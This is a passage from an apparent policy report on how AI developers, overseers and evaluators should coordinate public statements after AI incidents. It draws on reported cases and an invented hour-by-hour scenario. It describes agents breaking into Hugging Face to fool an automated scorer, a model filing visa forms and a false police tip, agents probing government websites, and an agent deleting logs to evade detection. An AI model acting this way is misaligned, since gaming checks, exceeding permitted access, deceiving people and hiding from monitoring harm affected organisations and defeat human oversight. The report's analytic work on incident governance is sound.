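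METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. A yes-or-no vote would have recorded METR's agreement but omitted the useful parts of its review, so the clauses above include a phrase for this case. In both reviews, METR expected Anthropic to revise its report in response. METR kept its review of the original version public beside the newer one and told readers to start with the original, so later negotiation could not erase the first objection.

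OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* promised an "independent report" from METR and Redwood Research on the July break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and whether the models had concealed anything or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed. This was fair, since perhaps a third of the benchmark's tasks were impossible, but it also invited an answer that would spread the blame. The agreement excluded the safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. It also left out whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern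 and how the behaviour had arisen in training, both of which METR had earlier said such an investigation should cover.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The 13 July cut-off also weakened the findings within the period, because agents had gained control of the servers holding the message records by the time OpenAI copied them on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the records, but could not rule it out.

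The investigators' first visit was planned to last two days. After they complained of gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. Their collection of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also closed to its own researchers.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the description of the scope and terms. It allowed the public report to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others in the public one. In return, the investigators stated at the top of the report that, apart from removals marked in the text, OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions. METR had done something similar in a 2025 pilot with Anthropic, when it judged that the company's redactions were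 justified on balance. Any protocol could copy this practice with little effort, and it would let readers know whether the missing information matters without revealing it.

The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They stood by their conclusions, but admitted that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting and negotiating redactions. An evaluator can therefore soften a report even when nobody has vetoed anything.

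OpenAI gave feedback on the investigators' draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Both reports came out on 26 August, OpenAI's at 37 pages and the investigators' at 91, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Readers had to go through both to find where they differed. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the benchmark's answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Most earlier accounts had said that the agents broke in to steal the answers. Forlini also pointed out that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents, while the investigators'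 report summarised them.

Anthropic has since offered METR broader terms for an investigation of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests.

| | OpenAI, July break-in | Anthropic, four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days planned, six in the end | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
| Records | Chosen by OpenAI, almost all from 7 to 13 July | Include transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
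| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |

Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. This is better, but the company under investigation still wrote the offer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models involved. Until a law requires that, a protocol could at least set the terms before an incident. It should also give the evaluator time to attach a note to the developer's report, and put the list of excluded questions on the first page.

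### An overseer that cannot publish

By May 2026 the US government had renegotiated CAISSI's voluntary testing agreements with developers to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, officials told the centre, then called CAISI, to pause its public reports on models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a report in *The Wall Street Journal*.

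On 8 November the Associated Press said that the reports had still not resumed. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISSI to report informally to one of its offices, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of NIST was temporarily running the centre, after one director lost the job within days of starting in April and the successor resigned after a few months.

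CAISSI can still publish guidance, including on how to test models, but apparently not the results of its own tests. It helped write the October guidance on incidents, and on 24 November it asked for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about how to measure the extra help that AI gives people.

The government has real reasons for this. The June instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and attackers can learn from a public report on such a model which one to use. Trump's order of 2 June set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and publishing the results could reveal what the government can detect and which weaknesses it worries about. Companies hand over unreleased models voluntarily, with a promise of confidentiality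 under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and doesn't mention the public. A White House spokeswoman described the president's AI policy as a "whole-of-government effort", which applies the one-voice argument to agencies.

These reasons justify withholding methods, test questions and detailed results, but not whether the overseer agrees with what a developer has told the public. The UK's AI Security Institute has published how far a model got through a simulated attack without explaining the attack. Confidentiality before release matters much less once anyone can buy the model. In a letter, the office of Republican Senator Budd accepted the security concerns and asked the White House to allow CAISI's research to be published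 "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Both evaluations cited in the letter were of Chinese models. An American agency can criticise those without contradicting any American company, so they are a poor guide to how freely it could disagree with one.

CAISI can still disagree with a developer in private and tell the rest of the government, but neither informs the public, as a dissent note is meant to. In the example of 100 cases, silence meant a 1 in 2 chance of disagreement only because the evaluator usually spoke. If an overseer never publishes, readers learn nothing from its silence, and the chance of disagreement stays at the initial 1 in 5. Meanwhile, the developer can truthfully say that the government tested its model, and many readers will take that as approval.

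If officials say nothing, other people will supply their own accounts. Simon (2026), who studied how rumours spread on WhatsApp after the kidnapping of three Israeli teenagers, recalls in *The Crowd in the Machine* that a military gag order left the public without official information. Unverified claims spread faster than anyone could check them, and no authority corrected them.

Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to suit the industry. Supporters reply that being close to the president could bring the centre attention and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and a body that can't afford to test models properly has no findings on which to base a disagreement. But a director who can lose the job within days is badly placed to contradict a company that the president has just praised.

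One way for a protocol to work around a silent overseer is to bar developers from mentioning a government test in a public statement unless the agency is free to publish one of the four phrases alongside it. Developers can adopt this rule without anyone's permission, and it would give them a reason to lobby for the agency's freedom to speak. OpenAI has already asked for more support for CAISI.

The second is to give the right to dissent to somebody who can use it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The developers will choose and pay these auditors, so the contracts they sign this month should include a right to publish a dissent note that the developer cannot veto. Three proposals in Congress would go further by creating a regulator with power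 to block dangerous models. All three would put it in the Commerce Department, where CAISSI already is. The law would need to give the new regulator a right to publish, because signing a protocol would not protect it from an order to stay silent.

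## Preventing contradictory announcements

When a developer and an overseer publish different accounts of one event, readers can't tell whether the two disagree or just didn't share information. The parties can find out by asking whether their accounts would still differ if each had read the other's draft and evidence. If so, the disagreement is real and belongs in a dissent note. Otherwise, the conflicting accounts have confused the public unnecessarily.

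Most avoidable contradictions have ordinary causes. One body may know a fact that another doesn't, or both may know it but describe it differently. They may also speak at different times, with the situation changing in between. Sometimes an official answers a question that only another body has the authority to answer, such as whether an act was a crime.

### Anthropic and the Super Intelligence Force, 9 October 2026

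In late September Anthropic discovered that its models had acted on outside websites in ways it had not intended. On Thursday 8 October it told the State Department about the visa applications that a test model had filed on the department's live website. On Friday it contacted the Super Intelligence Force and, late that day, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The Force gave its own statement to Axios, which printed it in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

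| Subject | Anthropic | The Force |
|---|---|---|
| What the models did | "Unintended model actions", including "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have" | "Unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" |
| Whose systems | Federal, state and local agencies, among others, with no names | "Government and other systems", with no names |
| Harm | "Minimal real-world impact" | The company must help the affected bodies and "any harmed Americans" |
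| Who has heard | Anthropic has briefed the White House and notified each agency | The Force expects "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public" |
| Why companies report | Anthropic wants to publish more often about how its models behave | Reporting is "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation" |

In almost every row, both statements could be true. But the Force's demand for transparency suggests that Anthropic had not informed the agencies, while Anthropic wrote that it had told them all. A list of who was told and when would have settled the question.

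The demand was also hard to reconcile with what other bodies wanted. Anthropic wrote that it had left organisations unnamed "to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems, and at their request". If any of the government agencies had made that request, one part of the government was demanding openness after another had asked not to be named.

"Fraudulent" was a poor choice of word. Fraud normally requires intent to deceive, and the Force did not identify anyone who intended to deceive. One of its co-chairs also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceptive practices, so readers could reasonably take the word as an accusation. But the word had some basis. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, the model that contacted the Philadelphia police had written "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area",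 although it had seen nobody.

Anthropic's word, "unintended", is also slanted, because it describes what the company wanted. One of the four kinds of behaviour on the company's list was exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, which most people would call hacking.

The Force and Anthropic did disagree about severity. Anthropic judged these cases much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September, while the Force treated them as a matter of national security. A dissent note could have stated this in two sentences. They may also have disagreed about whether companies must report, but that can be checked. The Force pointed to a "memorandum of understanding" with the companies and cited no law.

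The accounts changed further as journalists passed them on. The Force had written that "the company informed us" that the activity had stopped. Curi and colleagues and Stan both attributed that claim to the government, so within a day a company's assurance about itself was being reported as an official finding. The Axios headline called the incidents "breaches", although a State Department official said in the same article that nobody had compromised or hacked the department's systems. The headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, attributed "tried to break into" to Anthropic, whose own title had only "unintended model actions". One sentence of the Force's text, as Axios printed it, has "effected" for "affected" and "to" for "do". A second reader would have caught both errors and might also have questioned the word "fraudulent".

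### OpenAI, Transluce and the government websites

OpenAI and the evaluator Transluce described AI agents' visits to government websites, and two weeks later, on Friday 25 September, both spoke to the press. Huamani and Burke (2026) set their accounts side by side in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. Others followed within a week.

| Who spoke | Sites | What the agents did | Whose agents |
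|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 25 September | Two SEC sites, and Census Bureau data | Accessed publicly available information | OpenAI's |
| Transluce, 25 September | Department of Education | Tried a rudimentary hack, which failed | Apparently OpenAI's |
| Department of Education, 25 September | Its own | Had no impact that the department could find | Did not say |
| Transluce, 30 September | Library and Archives Canada | Sent 899 requests, of which 13 carried attacks that apparently failed | Not confidently attributed |
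| Asymmetric Security, 1 October | 55 public and private sites | Collected data, most of it public, and tried to create accounts | OpenAI's |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because OpenAI described what its agents obtained, while Transluce described how agents went about getting it. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), Transluce also listed the SEC among the targets and wrote that agents had sometimes violated sites' usage policies. An agent that downloads public figures in a way the site forbids fits both accounts.

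The site names added to the confusion. OpenAI mentioned the Census Bureau and Transluce mentioned the Commerce Department, which includes the bureau, so they may have meant the same activity. Anyone counting affected agencies could easily have counted it twice.

OpenAI could have settled whose agents tried to hack the Department of Education. Cable and colleagues found more than 200,000 requests to the site on 17 June, more than 10,000 of them with a tag beginning with "oai". The tag is fairly strong evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, but anyone could have added it, and only OpenAI had the logs. On 25 September OpenAI said it was reviewing Transluce's report. Transluce told the department about the attempt that same day, so officials had a few hours to check records from June before reporters called.

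News coverage soon dropped Transluce's caution. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, treated OpenAI's responsibility as settled. On 1 October Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, mentioned reports that OpenAI's agents had "hacked" the Department of Education. In six days the public account had changed from a failed attempt by agents that were apparently OpenAI's to a successful hack by OpenAI's agents.

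The same text can run under different headlines. Huamani and Burke's Associated Press story ran under a headline in which the models "engaged with" government websites. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* is the same story, with "after going rogue" in the headline. Moon (2026) used "infiltrated" in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*. Reuters' *AI Agents Tried To Hack A Canadian Government Website, Research Firm Says* (2026) handled the Canadian case better, because its headline attributed the claim to a research firm and did not mention OpenAI.

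One difference may be a real disagreement. Cable and colleagues found no case in their data of agents obtaining non-public information. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, wrote that most of what the agents collected was public, which implies that some of it wasn't. The two groups studied overlapping but different sets of sites, so both could be right.

### What conflicting messages do to trust and behaviour

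People cope with some contradictions quite well. In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions* (2021), Su, Burgeno and Joslyn gave participants snow forecasts from several sources and asked them to decide whether to close schools. Disagreement among the forecasts did not significantly reduce trust, though inaccurate forecasts did. Participants seemed to combine the forecasts into their own estimate, and the disagreement made them more cautious. In an earlier experiment, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) were surprised to find that trust rose when a forecast changed from one day to the next.

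Snow depth is a favourable case, however. Forecasters have no stake in the answer, everyone expects them to be unsure, and people can average two numbers, which is impossible with conflicting instructions such as "stay at home" and "go to work".

In March 2020, Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, dismissed the risks of COVID-19 and spoke against isolation while state governors were ordering it. *More than Words* (Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2023) combined election results with location data from more than 60 million mobile phones. After the president's remarks, people in areas that supported him distanced less than people elsewhere, a gap that had not been growing beforehand. The study can't separate the effect of the contradiction from that of the president's advice, which might have done as much damage if nobody had contradicted it.

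Contradictory announcements are common in a long emergency. In a US survey from April 2020, Nagler and colleagues found that about three-quarters of adults had recently heard health experts or politicians give COVID-19 information that seemed to conflict. This figure doesn't measure how people responded.

None of these studies involved an AI developer, but the contrast between the snow and Brazil studies suggests that preventing conflicting advice should take priority over preventing conflicting estimates. Conflicting advice can change what people do, and they may follow whichever speaker they already trusted, while conflicting estimates do less harm if each comes with its evidence. Nobody was giving the public advice on 9 October, so the direct harm was probably small. It could be much larger if the Force and a developer communicated in the same way during an attack on hospitals.

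### A sheet of numbered facts

A fact sheet is a list of short numbered statements that every party's press office works from. Nobody has to use its wording, but anyone who departs from it does so knowingly. For 9 October it might have looked like this:

| No. | Fact | Who vouches for it | Who else has checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test model submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August | Anthropic | State Department |
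| 2 | The department processed none of them, and nobody got into its systems | State Department | Nobody |
| 3 | On 18 July a model submitted a false homicide tip to a Philadelphia police website | Anthropic | Philadelphia police |
| 4 | Anthropic discovered these events in late September | Anthropic | Nobody |
| 5 | Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and the Force on 9 October | State Department, the Force | Anthropic |
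| 6 | The activity has stopped | Anthropic | Nobody |
| 7 | Models also acted on other agencies' sites, whose names the parties are withholding | Anthropic | The agencies concerned |

The last column would have kept fact 6 from being presented as a government finding. Fact 3 needs careful wording because police officials said they had received the tip, while other reports said it ended up as spam and never reached the police. Presumably the website received it but no officer read it. Saying the tip was "submitted" avoids the conflict between these accounts.

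Only the party that vouches for a fact can change it. The others can mark it as confirmed, unchecked or disputed, but they can't delete it. Each public statement gives the number and time of the version of the facts it relies on.

If a fact sheet contains an error, everyone repeats it, and readers mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. The figure of 5,000 barrels a day spread this way during the Gulf oil spill until outside scientists challenged it. The sheet should therefore bind only the parties that sign the protocol, leaving an evaluator such as Transluce free to read it and publish something different.

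The sheet can also end up with many blanks, because a developer's lawyers will see every numbered fact as an admission and will prefer "not yet known". Requiring a deadline for filling each blank would make this tactic visible, though it wouldn't end it.

### Shared words and separate remits

Parties should describe both what an agent did and the result, because the September accounts conflicted mainly when a speaker gave only one. For the Department of Education case, an agreed description could have been: "Agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the site, including a failed attempt to hack it. Nobody has found any effect on the site or its databases." OpenAI could have signed this without accepting that the agents were its own. Parties should leave out words that imply a legal finding, such as "fraud", until a prosecutor or a court uses them.

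The UK's AISI and Anthropic have come close to a common vocabulary. In August the institute reported "unsanctioned" behaviour by the model Claude Mythos 5 in a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) uses the same word and defines it as going beyond the intended scope of the test. Two weeks before that paper, the company wrote of "unintended" actions. The October guidance from US agencies uses "uninstructed". A reader could reasonably think the three words refer to different categories of misbehaviour.

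Agreed wording tends to become euphemistic because the developer benefits most from mild language and usually writes the first draft. For example, "interacted with" is accurate for almost anything an agent can do to a website. The affected party should have the final say over how statements describe what happened to its own systems. Headline writers aren't bound by the agreement and may still use different words.

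A remit is the set of questions that a speaker may answer on behalf of all parties. Officials divided their statements by subject during the Three Mile Island emergency, but parties to an AI protocol can agree on remits in advance.

| Question | Whose remit | Who answered in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did anybody get into this agency's systems? | The agency | The State and Education departments, both clearly |
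| Whose agent was it? | The developer | Transluce, while OpenAI was still reviewing |
| Was it fraud? | Prosecutors and courts | The Force |
| Must companies report it? | The body that enforces the rule, citing the rule | The Force, citing a memorandum |
| Where can people who suffered harm get help? | The developer, with the overseer checking | Nobody, though the Force mentioned "any harmed Americans" |

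Assigning each topic to one speaker can fail in two ways. A powerful official may speak on someone else's topic, and no protocol will stop a president from naming a culprit. When any speaker does this, the body responsible for the topic should publish its own answer the same day, without waiting for a retraction. Timid speakers may also use the assignments to avoid answering, so that the developer refers a reporter to the agency and the agency refers the reporter back. To prevent this, the parties can name one body that must answer any question the list of topics doesn't cover, even if the answer is that nobody knows.

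### Advance notice, linked statements and liaison officers

Before publishing, each party tells the others the time, the subject and, where possible, the text. As with the clearance window, nobody can use this notice to block a statement. On 9 October the Force gave its statement exclusively to one news outlet, which is hard to combine with notifying anyone else. Advance notice also lets a recipient publish a friendlier version at 5 p.m. if bad news is due at 6. The parties could agree that anyone who does this gets only an hour's notice for the following year, though that would matter less to the White House than to a regulator or a rival company.

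A single page that links to every party's statement makes them easier to compare. AISI published its first report on the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August, describing unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs that affected real people and organisations. On 23 October Anthropic published its assessment alongside what it called an independent report on AISI's website, and linked to that report. AISI had run the test itself, so a report on its site is independent of Anthropic but not of the incident.

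A page of links has two weaknesses. Whoever runs it decides what belongs on it, and a developer might leave out a hostile evaluator's statement. The parties can avoid this if each keeps its own copy of the list and must add any statement by a signatory, an affected party or an evaluator within a day. Most people also see only a headline, so the page won't reach them.

Each body needs a liaison officer to send these notices and keep the lists, with a deputy and a phone that somebody answers at night. This gives the other bodies a single contact. Without liaison officers, *n* bodies would have to maintain *n*(*n* − 1)/2 working relationships, which is 15 for six bodies and 66 for 12. The officer must be able to see drafts before release and phone the person who signs them.

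The State Department heard from Anthropic a day before the Force did. A liaison officer there could have told the Force that nobody had processed the applications, and the Force might then have used milder language. But liaison officers know only what their colleagues share, and they eventually leave the job. Stan reports that the Force's planned system for early warnings from companies will also cover jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its rules. The same system could carry notices from the government to companies at little extra cost.

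### Several countries, several clocks

Contradictory announcements are harder to prevent when an incident crosses a border. On 23 September, Transluce's *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described agents trying to hack an Australian government website in June. The next day, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Australia's disclosure that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information. The day after that, OpenAI described access to publicly available information in the United States. All three accounts could be accurate, but someone who followed only OpenAI's announcement would have thought the matter much milder than someone who followed Australia's disclosure.

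Shared acronyms also cause confusion. Canada's AI safety institute is called CAISI, and the American centre used the same acronym until September. For more than a year, a headline about "CAISI" could refer to either government, and the two neighbouring countries had incidents in the same week. Cross-border statements should always name the country.

The rules also need to settle which government leads. After a nuclear accident, the country where it happened leads, but an AI incident may involve a developer in California, a server in Germany and a victim in Australia. Giving the lead to the developer's home government would usually mean the United States, whose AI center, CAISI, apparently can't publish its findings. It seems better to have no overall leader. Each government would speak about harm in its own territory, and the developer's home overseer would confirm only that it has a report.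 No government would announce victims in another country without giving that country's liaison officer a few hours' warning, unless people there are in danger. Countries with no AI institute would need a default contact, probably their national cybersecurity agency.

Legal deadlines differ too. In the invented break-in at the freight company, the developer makes its first public statement on 4 March, but European rules give it until 8 March to report to the AI Office. If it waited until then, officials in Brussels would learn of a European incident from the news. The developer should therefore file everywhere before it publishes anywhere, even if its first report is thin. Its lawyers may object that a thin report starts further deadlines and gives a regulator reason to complain about its quality, as apparently happened to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

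Time zones complicate the clearance window and also make dates ambiguous. The freight statement that goes out at 8 a.m. on 4 March in San Francisco appears at 3 a.m. on 5 March in Canberra. Statements should give dates and times in full, with the time zone. The Force wrote "earlier today" on 9 October, and a week later Stan reported that it had sent its warning to companies "this week". Readers could have concluded that there had been a second incident.

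Simon, who studied the WhatsApp rumours during the 2014 kidnapping, tried with colleagues to settle such matters in advance for Israel and Jordan. They worked on a procedure for emergency social media and tested it in an exercise. That is encouraging, because London, Brussels and Washington start with far more trust. But one obstacle particular to AI is that the AI Office's natural American contact is CAISI, whose job includes arguing abroad against rules like the ones the AI Office enforces.

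## Writing, rehearsing and checking a protocol: a worked run

The rules on triggers, speakers, drafts, corrections and disagreement fit into ten clauses, or about two pages. Each clause has an alternative that some of the parties would prefer.

| Clause | What the parties agree | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parties | Developers, one named overseer per government, and evaluators with access to a developer's records all sign. Affected parties don't sign, but may correct and dissent as if they had | Developers sign with one government only |
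| 2. Triggers | The four severity levels, plus a crossed red line or a change in the company's conduct after a test | The legal definition of a reportable incident |
| 3. Contacts | Each party names a liaison officer and two deputies, with phones that somebody answers at night. Another party rings them unannounced every month | A shared mailbox |
| 4. First speaker | At level 3 the developer publishes within 24 hours of linking its system to the incident, and the overseers confirm that they have a report. The affected party speaks when it likes | An overseer speaks first, or everyone signs one text |
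| 5. Clearance window | The others get four hours to comment but no veto. A leak closes the window | Nobody publishes until everyone approves |
| 6. Fact sheet | The parties share one numbered list. Only the party that vouches for a fact may change it | Each press office keeps its own notes |
| 7. Dissent notes | Each party picks one of four phrases, from "agrees" to "has not seen enough to say", and may add 150 words | The parties negotiate until one text suits them all |
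| 8. Revision log | The publisher lists every change to a date, number, name or piece of advice, and sends it to everyone who got the earlier version | The publisher edits the page |
| 9. Secrecy | A party that withholds a detail names the kind of detail, the risk, and the date when it will reconsider | A general confidentiality clause |
| 10. Review | An outsider reviews each level 3 or 4 incident within 60 days of the last update, and the parties revise the text once a year | Each party reviews itself |

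Inside a single company, one team can run all of this. In *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation from Google's Trust & Safety division, Kumakaw advises that the same team own both the live incident document and the main communication channels. Parties with opposed interests can't share a press office, so here only the fact sheet has a single keeper. The developer's liaison officer keeps it, and everyone can see the edit history.

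Lawyers will probably fight hardest over clause 9. It follows Xiyue, who wants every act of secrecy tied to a specific, identified risk and open to later review. The clause would allow "We are withholding the product's name until 1 June so that its maker can fix the flaw" but not "We cannot comment further."

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) lists nine topics that an organisation's AI incident policy should address. The protocol's ten clauses cover who takes part, who decides, what people say during and after the incident, and who revises the rules. They leave out sorting incidents by urgency, reproducing the fault and keeping evidence intact, which belong in the engineers' containment plan. Brennen also warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so no clause makes the first statement wait until the cause is known.

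### One invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose that on Wednesday 5 May 2027 an agent that a Californian developer is testing finds a password in public code and uses it to enter the network of a company in Leipzig that bills tenants for heating. Over six hours it opens 212 sessions there and copies a file of 41,000 rows. At 9 a.m. on Sunday 9 May an engineer in San Francisco recognises the agent's traces in a log, and the 24-hour deadline starts.

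One evaluator already has access to the developer's records. The three overseers are CAISI in the United States, the EU's AI Office, and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. The example assumes that the White House lets CAISI publish a short form giving the developer's name, the time its report arrived and the provisional severity level.

| Hour | San Francisco | Leipzig | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
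| 0 | Sun 9 a.m. | Sun 6 p.m. | The engineer makes the link, and the developer stops the model |
| 1 | 10 a.m. | 7 p.m. | The developer phones the heating company and the overseers. Nobody at the AI Office answers, so it leaves a message and emails the report |
| 2 | 11 a.m. | 8 p.m. | The fact sheet opens with nine facts, four of them blank |
| 4 | 1 p.m. | 10 p.m. | The heating company warns its customers |
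| 5 | 2 p.m. | 11 p.m. | The developer sends its draft to 14 people, with comments due by hour 9 |
| 7 | 4 p.m. | Mon 1 a.m. | A reporter emails the developer, quoting a sentence from the draft. The window closes |
| 8 | 5 p.m. | 2 a.m. | The developer publishes, and CAISSI and the BSI publish their forms |
| 15 | Mon midnight | 9 a.m. | The AI Office finds the report and publishes its form, seven hours late |
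| 24 | 9 a.m. | 6 p.m. | The developer publishes its first scheduled update |
| 30 | 3 p.m. | Tue midnight | The evaluator tells the others that the agent seems to have hidden its tracks. The developer disagrees |
| 34 | 7 p.m. | 4 a.m. | On the public page, the evaluator's phrase changes from "agrees" to "disagrees" |

The developer uses the hour after the reporter's email to add the comments it has, then publishes. Nobody spends Sunday night looking for the leaker. The statement has two faults that somebody in Leipzig would have caught. It says the agent copied data on 41,000 people, but the file holds 41,000 bills for 17,500 households. It also dates the break-in to 5 May without giving a time zone, while the heating company's notice says 6 May. Both dates are right, because the agent got in at 4:10 p.m. in San Francisco, which was 1:10 a.m. the next day in Leipzig.

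The leak did less damage than it seems, because the window would have closed at 3 a.m. in Leipzig anyway and the heating company has no night shift. The developer could have sent its draft at hour 14, when offices in Leipzig opened, and still met its deadline. But then the reporter's email would have arrived before anyone outside the developer had checked any of the draft. It would be easier to ask the heating company, in the first phone call, for somebody who can check numbers overnight.

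| Time | Developer | Heating company | Evaluator | Overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 4 | Nothing | An intruder copied billing records on 6 May. Ignore emails offering refunds. We don't know who did it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hour 24 | Corrects 41,000 people to 17,500 households. Level 3, with level 4 not ruled out. The agent likely entered no other network | Gives the same count and a phone number for tenants | "Agrees", after reading a fifth of the logs | All three forms are out. The BSI repeats the advice to tenants |
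| Hour 72 | Has checked all 212 sessions. Says a clean-up script deleted the missing log files | Confirms that the file held no bank details | "Disagrees", with a note of 140 words | The BSI and the AI Office have "not seen enough to say". CAISSI adds nothing |
| Day 5 | Withdraws a claim, because the agent also entered a printing firm's server | Says the printing firm posts its bills | No change | The AI Office confirms that the formal report arrived on time |
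| Day 15 | Withdraws most of its explanation for the missing files. Rules out level 4 | Closes the phone line | A shorter note, now only about motive | The BSI and the AI Office "agree" with the level |

The disputed finding concerns the 38 of 212 sessions with missing log files. The evaluator thinks the agent deleted the files to avoid detection. The developer says its clean-up script sometimes deletes logs by accident. Both claims are plausible on Monday afternoon, and Xiyue lists faulty logging among the innocent explanations for apparent evasion.

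The developer can test its explanation by checking how often the script deletes logs in ordinary sessions. It did so in 120 of 4,000, or 3%. At that rate the script would have deleted logs in about six of the 212 sessions, which leaves 32 unexplained. By day 15 the developer accepts that the agent deleted those files. The parties still disagree about why, because in nine sessions the agent had written that it was freeing disk space. The evaluator doesn't believe that was the reason and says so in its shorter note. The advice to tenants stays the same throughout.

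The rules for dissent notes cover only disagreements that arise while the parties are checking a draft. This dispute arises at hour 30, when no draft is in circulation and the next update is 42 hours away. If the evaluator had to wait for that update, the page would show "agrees" for almost two days after it stopped being true. So the phrase should change within four hours, and the full note can follow with the next update.

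On Thursday an outside security researcher in Vienna found the third error by recognising the agent's traces on the printing firm's server. The researcher wrote to the developer, which warned the firm within the hour and published the correction with Friday's update.

### Two published proposals

Xiyue's August 2026 essay proposes a slower pace. For the first six hours, the lab preserves evidence and may have reason to declare only that something anomalous happened. Up to hour 24, an independent evaluator tests the lab's account. Officials make decisions on the second day, and public communication comes between hours 48 and 72. Xiyue calls these shifts in emphasis, not strict phases, and describes the essay as an early-stage proposal meant to draw criticism.

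In the Leipzig incident, this timetable would have left the reporter's version of the cause unanswered from hour 7 until at least hour 48. But Xiyue has in mind a different event that is not yet public, in which a model seems to have written a working exploit and evaded monitoring. Under the ten clauses this would be a capability jump, and the developer could wait up to 30 days before telling the public, so Xiyue's timetable is faster by weeks.

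The case for speaking on the first day is stronger when a break-in has a victim, because people may need to act at once. The utility at Three Mile Island also lost credibility partly by waiting. The best objection comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which warns that deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume the root cause is already known. Its warning concerns reports to authorities, but public statements carry the same risk. In the Leipzig incident, the developer's worst mistake was to blame its clean-up script at hour 72, before it had done the count. Xiyue's rule of preserving evidence before interpreting it would have prevented that. A developer can follow the rule for explanations and still publish on the first day what happened and whom it affected.

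For capability jumps, neither the three-day nor the 30-day period is based on data. Three days is probably too short to verify a claim about biological weapons, for example.

Chatham House, a foreign policy think tank in London, argues that governments should draft crisis agreements in advance because they will not have time to negotiate from scratch during a crisis. Its example is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, was ready years before governments adopted an amendment in Kigali in 2016. This supports drafting early, though it also shows that a good draft can go unadopted for years.

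Chatham House wants a fixed core of obligations and language, with modules that parties can match to the crisis. In the ten clauses, the deadlines and the four phrases could form the core, and each country's contacts, legal deadlines and languages could go in an annex.

The ten clauses differ from Chatham House's proposal in what the parties would say. Chatham House recommends joint attribution, in which governments publicly name a culprit together, and exercises in which officials practise presenting a crisis as a shared international threat. It cites the UK and the EU, which jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat in December 2024. That approach suits allies accusing a hostile state, because the accused does not help write the statement, but after an AI agent escapes, its developer does. Chatham House also recalls how rival accounts of COVID-19's origin fed conspiracy theories. The underlying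 trouble there was a lack of evidence, which a joint statement would not have supplied.

There is much better evidence for writing the rules in advance than for a shared narrative. The commission on Three Mile Island blamed the lack of a public information plan, and officials who take part in AI crisis exercises keep asking for plans.

### What exercises have tested

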